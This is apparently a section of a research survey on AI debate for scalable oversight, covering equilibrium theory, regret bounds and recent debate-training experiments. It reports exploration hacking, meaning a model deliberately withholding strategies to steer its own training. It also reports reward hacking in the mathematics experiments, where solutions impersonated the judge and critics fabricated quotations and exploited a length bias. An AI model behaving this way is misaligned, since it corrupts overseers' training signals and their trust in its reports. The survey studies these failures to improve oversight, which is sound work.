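One remedy is to train against a pool of opponents saved from earlier stages. If 5% of Bob's opponents are old versions of Alice that always lie, searching adds an average of 0.10 to his payoff and subtracts only 0.02, so he keeps searching. But he practises only on old lies and may still miss new ones. Irving and colleagues note that such a pool is neither guaranteed to work nor always necessary. The first AlphaGo system used one, but later versions learned Go without it.

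Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update of Alice. Since Bob is the follower in their equilibrium, Alice should learn from debates in which he has already adapted to her current strategy. In the game above, a fully adapted Bob searches whenever Alice lies more than 1% of the time, so she cannot gain by lying more often than that. If both debaters are updated equally often, she can profit from a new kind of lie until Bob adapts to it.

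The extra updates make training take more compute. They are also hard to combine with self-play in which one network plays both roles, because every update to Bob also changes Alice. Most importantly, they help only if training can find a good response. In the proof for prover-estimator debate, constructing such a Bob takes exponential time, and UK AISI suspects that this is unavoidable without further assumptions.

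If a fixed program plays Bob, as it can in the debate with a sensitivity check, only Alice is trained. Bob then cannot lose the ability to catch her, so this kind of cycle cannot start.

### Learning in very large games

When two players repeat a zero-sum game, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's average *regret* per round shrinks to zero. A player's regret over T rounds is how much more the player would have earned by always using the single best action, given what the opponent did.

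The difficulty for debate is the number of possible actions, N. If an action is a statement of 1,000 bits, then N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and standard algorithms need computation per round that grows at least in proportion to N. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study what a player can achieve with an oracle that returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. An earlier lower bound shows that an exact oracle is not enough in general, because an efficient algorithm may still have regret on the order of √N. For 1,000-bit statements that is 2⁵⁰⁰, so learning could take far longer than any feasible training run.

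The situation changes if the oracle adds random noise to the value of each action before choosing the best one. An opponent can no longer predict exactly what the learner will do. An existing method that uses such an oracle, called *follow the perturbed leader*, keeps regret to

O(√(T ln N)).

The number of actions now affects the regret bound only through its logarithm, which is about 693 for 1,000-bit statements. Chen and colleagues extend this to a second kind of regret, which measures what a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it came up. Their algorithm keeps both kinds of regret within the same bound but makes more calls to the oracle. The older method is enough for a zero-sum debate.

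Dividing by T gives the average regret per round. Ignoring constant factors, this average falls to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds and to 0.01 after about 7 million. Reaching the 0.0001 that prover-estimator debate requires in the ten-level example would take over 50 billion rounds. These figures are upper bounds, and a particular game may need far fewer rounds. But they treat a single statement as the whole action, while a debater's full strategy covers every question and every possible reply, so its N is far larger.

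The guarantee also applies to average play over the whole of training. Two players can cycle around an equilibrium forever while their average play converges to it. Developers normally deploy the final model, which might come from a point in the cycle where Alice is lying. For the guarantee to apply, they would have to save many versions during training and pick one at random for each question.

The largest gap is that the result assumes an oracle that finds the best reply to all of an opponent's past arguments, which is what training is supposed to teach a debater. The result shows that good responses and some randomness are enough for learning in an enormous game, but it doesn't show that gradient descent can find good responses.

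Buhl and colleagues offer weak evidence that training might find an equilibrium. An algorithm can find the equilibrium of a leader-follower game in linear time if the payoffs fit in a table, but debate has far too many strategies to fit in one. They also warn that training could stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves either debater's reward but a large one would.

### Premise 5: the debaters explore

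Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model has tried and that earned a high reward. If Bob never tries a certain kind of objection, training cannot reinforce it, even if it would win. If he tries it in one debate in a million, a training run of 100,000 debates has only about a 10% chance of including it. Both debaters' rewards may level off, and training will look finished although a much better strategy exists.

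This can happen by accident, but in *exploration hacking* a model deliberately avoids some strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument he knows because he doesn't want people to learn about it. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that this is a possible failure mode of reinforcement learning in sufficiently capable language models.

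Equilibrium theorems do not address exploration hacking, in which a model gives up reward now to influence how training changes it. The theorems assume that a debater who could earn more by changing strategy will do so.

The problem is central to Buhl and colleagues' safety case. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In their setting, an AI company uses an AI agent for research, and the agent might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre and sends out a paper at the end of each run. The case rests on four claims.

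1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Its error rate stays low during use, because debate training continues.
4. That many errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

To support claim 1, developers would need to show that a pair of debaters with realistic amounts of computation can reach such an equilibrium. They would also need to show that training has stopped improving either debater, and that it stopped at the global equilibrium rather than somewhere worse. The last step requires an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that strategies the models haven't tried would not earn them substantially more reward. Buhl and colleagues regard exploration hacking as the main threat to this step, but describe that view as mostly a hunch.

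Claim 4 shows how much the error rate matters. It rests on the cautious assumption that every error is as harmful as it can be. If a run contains 1,000 actions and 5% of them are wrong, it contains about 50 bad actions, so the case works only if sabotage would take more than that. To reduce the expected number to ten, the agent would have to be right 99% of the time. In the ten-level example of prover-estimator debate, that accuracy would require the debaters to come within about 0.00002 of their best rewards.

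Nobody yet knows how to obtain an exploration guarantee. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas:

- train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring;
- sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much better the best of them does;
- look in the network's internal structure for signs that other training data would raise its reward sharply;
- build models that hold back on purpose, and test which training methods overcome it;
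- keep Alice fixed and train Bob further to beat her.

Equilibrium requires Bob to play his best response, and training him further tests whether he was doing so. If Alice's reward then falls substantially, he was not. If it stays the same, that is some evidence that he was, but it could also stay the same because Bob was withholding an objection and kept withholding it during the extra training.

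With this approach, developers only have to show that the model is not giving up reward in a game with a known scoring rule, without having to define or detect scheming in general. UK AISI also asks whether a new protocol could prevent exploration hacking by design, perhaps by letting debaters propose improvements to answers that are correct but not the best available.

A guarantee that debaters explore thoroughly is useful only if the judge is accurate, because debaters who try everything that might earn a reward will also find the questions that people consistently get wrong.

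## Experiments that train debaters

Flattened reward curves are weak evidence of an honest equilibrium, because the curves would also flatten if the debaters had stopped exploring or the judge had stopped responding to better arguments. A convincing experiment would have to establish all of the following.

- Honest play wins more often as training proceeds. To check this, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but keep out of the reward.
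- No later opponent can exploit honest play. If experimenters freeze an honest debater and go on training its opponent, the honest debater's win rate should hold up.
- Neither result depends on the judge already knowing the answer. If the judge would reach the same verdict without a debate, the experiment measures only the judge's own ability.

Experiments that train debaters need to test whether correct answers keep earning more reward than wrong ones after the debaters have had time to learn the judge's weaknesses. Rising accuracy alone doesn't show this, because training against almost any competent judge raises accuracy for a while.

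### Competition mathematics with a weaker judge

The most extensive experiment so far took place at Google DeepMind, where Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a language model on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They report the experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, in which the reward is based on another model's verdict. *Reward hacking* means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

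One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both debaters with different instructions for each role. A debate runs as follows.

1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads it and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times, independently.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

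If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Each debater can reason privately before writing and is penalized for exceeding the word limit. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout training. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The debating model starts slightly below that level and soon passes it.

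Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone. In the baseline, the same judge reads her solution without a critique. In the other, a program checks her final answer against the known answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge-based reward could achieve.

| Who trains | Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | Judge | 3 | 72.6% |
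| Alice and Bob | Judge | 4 | 74.7% |
| Alice alone | Answer checker | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer checker. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. When Alice trained alone, her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, but in the debates accuracy stayed near its highest value. This matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

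To measure the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and around 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts 70 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.73. If the judge instead accepts 20 of the 25 wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.19, even though 75 of the 100 verdicts are right. The coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

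The transcripts suggest why. When Alice trained alone, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop the same habits in the debates, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

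This is good evidence that a critic can keep the reward tied to correct answers for longer. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because the experiment scored only final answers, and Alice can reach a correct one through bad reasoning.

### Whether play had settled

A stable win rate does not show that learning has stopped, since both debaters may be improving at the same speed. For the run with a 100-word limit, Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from the same stage of training, from 5% of the training steps earlier, and from 5% later.

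Later versions of Alice won more often against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training. Later versions of Bob did better against a fixed Alice only for about the first 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and the results showed no clear sign of cycling.

If the debaters had been cycling quickly through strategies, each would have kept finding replies to what the other had just been doing, so later versions should have beaten slightly earlier opponents. The matches are evidence against fast cycling, but a slow cycle could still produce differences too small to see over 5% of training. The matches also can't reveal a winning strategy that Bob never tried.

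Kenton and colleagues came closest to training a new opponent against a frozen Alice. They used an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash as Alice and trained Bob using the known answers. In one version, Bob had to say whether Alice's answer was correct, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and he improved slowly.

Bob could therefore learn to recognise many wrong answers without being able to persuade the judge to reject them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too noisy to learn from, or may change its decision too rarely. In either case, Bob's performance in the main experiment could also have levelled off while Alice was still making mistakes that a better critic could exploit.

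There is also direct evidence of an exploit, which the main experiment prevents with a word limit. Without the limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, adds that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to a hacked judge by default unless the rules restrict the players. Play in the main experiment therefore settled in a game from which the experimenters had removed the best exploit they knew of.

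A drawback of the word limit is that Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. The limit also didn't make him honest. Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob in most runs to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training, but rarely did later. He pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, and also complained about ambiguities such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When he was told to attack every solution instead, he ended up behaving the same way.

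Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, as long as Alice learns to answer correctly. They plan to use only Alice's first answer after training, and they compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This is a weaker goal than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped in 2018 that both debaters would tell the truth in every equilibrium. It also depends more on the judge, because a judge who believes Bob's lies takes reward away from Alice when she is correct.

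### A judge that needs the debate

The judge in the main experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems without help. The format also gave it a reason to solve them, because it had to assess Alice's final answer, and an error in her reasoning doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. After accepting Bob's objection, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than checking one step.

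Kenton and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a weakened judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. They also added a version in which Alice could answer Bob's critique.

The weakened judge was least reliable when Alice trained alone, more reliable with a critique, and most reliable with a critique and a rebuttal. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, it nearly matched the accuracy the ordinary judge had achieved with a critique alone. The rebuttal gave no advantage in preliminary runs with the ordinary judge. These results are the experiment's best evidence that debate can make up for something the judge lacks.

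In debates without a rebuttal, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and wrote in bold and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, she also used bold type, capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement a tentative positive sign for extra rounds, but concede that neither debater behaved as they had hoped.

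Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, though she sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised her accuracy to about the usual peak, which suggests that solving the problems was an easier way to win than defending errors. But Alice also abandoned the instruction when she trained without an opponent, so this part of the result doesn't depend on debate. An instruction is also easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in earlier training, and they describe their test as relatively mild.

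### Does Bob have to learn too?

Debate is supposed to work because each side adapts to the other. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues replaced the learning Bob with a fixed model. The results were similar to or worse than those from training Alice alone, so the team concluded that Bob must train alongside her.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first results on debate in 2026, found no such need. It imitated the effect of training, without training any models, by using *best-of-n* selection, where a model writes several texts and only the one that does best with the judge counts. Its debaters could in effect try out moves on the actual judge, like the players in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits.

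For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some experiments, 20 rebuttals to each critique. That is over 52,000 texts, at a cost of about $500 per question. A judge model, Qwen3.6-35B, then gave Alice's probability of winning for each combination. If one draws n texts at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, the text ranked r-th from the bottom wins with probability

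(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution is chosen 18% of the time, versus 2% at random. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, describes a Bob who picks the most damaging of several critiques. Arcadia could therefore increase the pressure on each side separately without generating new texts.

The experiment covered 28 questions from three benchmarks: programming problems, grid puzzles, and theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. When Alice selected solutions for the judge alone, her accuracy on the programming and Lean problems fell as her win rate rose. A single critique from Bob reversed this. Using the best of ten critiques instead of Bob's first made no measurable difference to Alice's accuracy.

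Arcadia doesn't consider this conclusive. Selecting among a limited number of critiques gives noisy estimates, and Bob's effort may matter only after Alice has learned to exploit an unchanging critic. Alice can't learn this under best-of-n, which chooses among texts the model already writes and doesn't carry a successful trick from one question to the next.

When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, learning to convince the judge still transferred to new problems better than learning the mathematics did. Their explanation is that a judge may make the same mistake on many kinds of question, whereas many mathematical skills apply to only a few. This transfer could reconcile the two results, since a fixed Bob may be enough when Alice picks the best of ten solutions, but not over a long training run in which she can learn a trick that beats him on every problem. The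 comparison is rough, though, because Kenton and colleagues mention their runs with a fixed Bob only briefly and give no figures.

Results also conflict on whether the judge stays reliable. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the debaters. Alice's accuracy rose there too, but Bob learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and this hacking grew worse during training. The two experiments differ in models, problems and training methods. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues believe this is why the experimenters restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens.

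### Prover-estimator debate in practice

None of the equilibrium theorems exactly describes these experiments, which used short exchanges about one written answer. Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate itself, using questions from QuALITY, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.

Each debate starts from the claim that a particular answer is correct. Once the debate reaches a simple subclaim, a larger model (GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) checks that subclaim several times and takes the majority verdict. Alice and Bob started as separate copies of the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. Guan and Hou also tried versions with three and eight billion parameters.

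Guan and Hou gave Bob the larger model's verdicts on the subclaims and trained him to reduce his *Brier score*, the average squared difference between his probabilities and those verdicts. The score is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 if he always says 50%. This training differs from the zero-sum game in the theorem. Alice earned rewards for exposing Bob's errors and for reaching correct final answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Bob updated after every batch of debates and Alice after every fifth, which fits the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to let Bob adapt first.

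Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed near 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and his Brier score fluctuated throughout. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she behaved almost the same as the original model. The larger versions did no better, although the eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

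Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the theorem's incentives and gradient-based training, and that the failure was not merely a matter of scale. Their evidence does not separate the two explanations, because Bob failed at ordinary supervised learning, where he had labels to copy and no strategic choice to make. He had more help than real training would provide. If a model can't estimate whether a statement about a passage is true even with such labels, the experiment is not a fair test of the game built on those estimates.

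Alice also had little opportunity to learn. She was updated every fifth round, and training lasted at most 100 rounds for the smallest model, so she received no more than 20 updates. The penalty also discouraged large changes. Guan and Hou mention strategies that exploit Bob's weaknesses, but Alice hardly changed and mostly lost reward, so her results are not good evidence of such a strategy.

Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and weak control over the quality of the subclaims among their limitations. They also found that the larger model's verdicts were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. They suggest making these verdicts reliable first, then training Bob alone until his probabilities are accurate, and only then training Alice against him. If she still learned nothing against an accurate Bob, the case for a structural mismatch would be much stronger. The experiment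 shows that the protocol is hard to run with small models, but it is not evidence against the theorem.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had earlier used QuALITY to train debaters through self-play on questions with two possible answers, using a method that teaches a model to prefer the better of two texts. Their paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first significant gain in a judge's accuracy from training language models to debate. An attempt in 2023 had not produced one.

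*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes experiments in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. Debaters can support their claims with quotations that the system verifies as genuine. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Debate was the only method compared in which more skilful models significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

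A strength of this design is that the judge clearly doesn't know the answer. But the debaters' advantage over the judge is access to the text rather than better reasoning, and certified quotations resemble the pixels that players in the 2018 experiment could not fake. The system also assigns each debater a side, so one of them always has to defend the wrong answer. The experiment can therefore show that skilful debate helps a judge find the truth, but not that a debater would learn to tell the truth if it could choose which answer to defend.

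In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of selecting for persuasion alone. They left the model's weights unchanged and evolved its instructions for how to argue. They began with 35 instructions in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, debaters using these instructions competed in debates about hidden QuALITY texts. The researchers kept the better half of each family and had a language model write variations on those instructions.

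More persuasive strategies also led to more accurate verdicts. In one experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a strategy's rating and the judge's accuracy was 0.892. That figure comes from only ten questions, and the strategies include a family that the researchers deliberately kept weak, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

In an example run with 100 questions, strategies based on rational argument took an early lead in the ratings, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two of 20 generations. Two generations are too few to establish a trend. Still, the result doesn't fit the hope that honesty wins more often as play improves.

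### Does truth help before any debate training?

Debate training has a favourable starting point if existing models already argue better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models do this on moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They asked four models each question five times, then again in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its view. The models then argued both sides of these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

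All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view. This seems to support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge may have shared the debaters' views. The judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating. If the models and the judge learned similar opinions from similar training data, a model would win more often with its own opinion even if it argued no better for it.

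In the same experiment, however, a different model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without knowing which side their author believed, and it rated those that went against the author's belief as clearer and more relevant. When debaters knew that the judge leaned toward the opposite view, they often chose to defend that view instead of their own. When they spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage in five of the six pairings of models. Bob had the same advantage in the mathematics debates because he could adapt his critique to a finished solution.

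Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, on questions with definite answers, debate helps some weak judges a great deal and others not at all. Alice writes a program or solves a grid puzzle, and Bob says whether he agrees with her answer and why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the baseline, Alice argues for her answer without Bob. The table below shows how the judge's score changes when Bob joins. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

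| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score, points | Checked, Alice alone | Checked, with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

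The last two score changes are not statistically significant, and the first shrinks to 7.3 points when the judge gets simpler instructions. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when Bob can classify answers better than the judge can and the judge checks what he says. In the two failures, Bob was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge tended to summarise his objections without testing them. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

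Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. In training, this mistake is more damaging than rejecting correct answers because it rewards bad work. Almost all of the benefit came from Bob's opening statement, and later rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Arcadia found that a rebuttal improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs. The value of further rounds seems to depend on the task and the judge.

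These gains may not persist after training. In this set-up Bob is free to agree with Alice, and in the three successful pairings the judge did about as well as Bob because it adopted his opinion. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob rarely conceded once he was rewarded only when the judge rejected Alice's answer, so the judge could no longer learn much from the mere fact that he objected.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human judges with AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing a single consultant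 did not help. People tested on a related question after the debate scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance.

Results for the AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate seems to have strengthened whatever Sonnet 4 already believed. When the researchers gave it a false belief at the start, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% over the debate, and when they gave it a true belief, its accuracy rose slightly.

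This conflicts with the large gains that Elasky and colleagues found for three weak judges, plausibly because the tasks differed. A judge can test a program on an example or compare a proposed rule with a puzzle's grids, but it can't check a claim about the history of supersonic flight by reading two arguments. The debaters' roles also differed, since Carro and colleagues required one copy of Opus to defend a falsehood, whereas Elasky and colleagues let Bob give his own view. Neither study settles whether a judge can rely on debate when it can't check the arguments, which is the case that matters most for supervising more capable systems.

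### No test of obfuscated arguments

None of these experiments tests whether trained debaters produce obfuscated arguments, or whether a trained opponent can withstand them. Guan and Hou used the protocol designed for this problem, but they built no arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. Elasky and colleagues say the concern does not directly apply to their protocol. QuALITY questions are also a poor test, because a debater with the whole text can usually look for the passage that settles the question.

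The mathematics debates are closer to doubly-efficient debate because Bob has enough private reasoning to go through Alice's complete solution line by line. Alice has little room to build an obfuscated argument in a solution to a competition problem.

For a proper test, experimenters could write arguments for false conclusions, vary the number of steps and plant a single error at a known place. They could then measure how often Bob finds the error, and whether training leads Alice towards arguments whose errors he misses. Guan and Hou recommend such tests once training is stable enough.

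In some of Kenton and colleagues' runs, Bob struggled to convince the judge of the right verdict, which resembles a symptom of obfuscation. He may have known that an answer was wrong without being able to find the faulty step, or he may have named the step and failed to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues did not analyse the transcripts of these runs in detail. Checking whether Bob's unsuccessful critiques identified real errors would help distinguish the two explanations.
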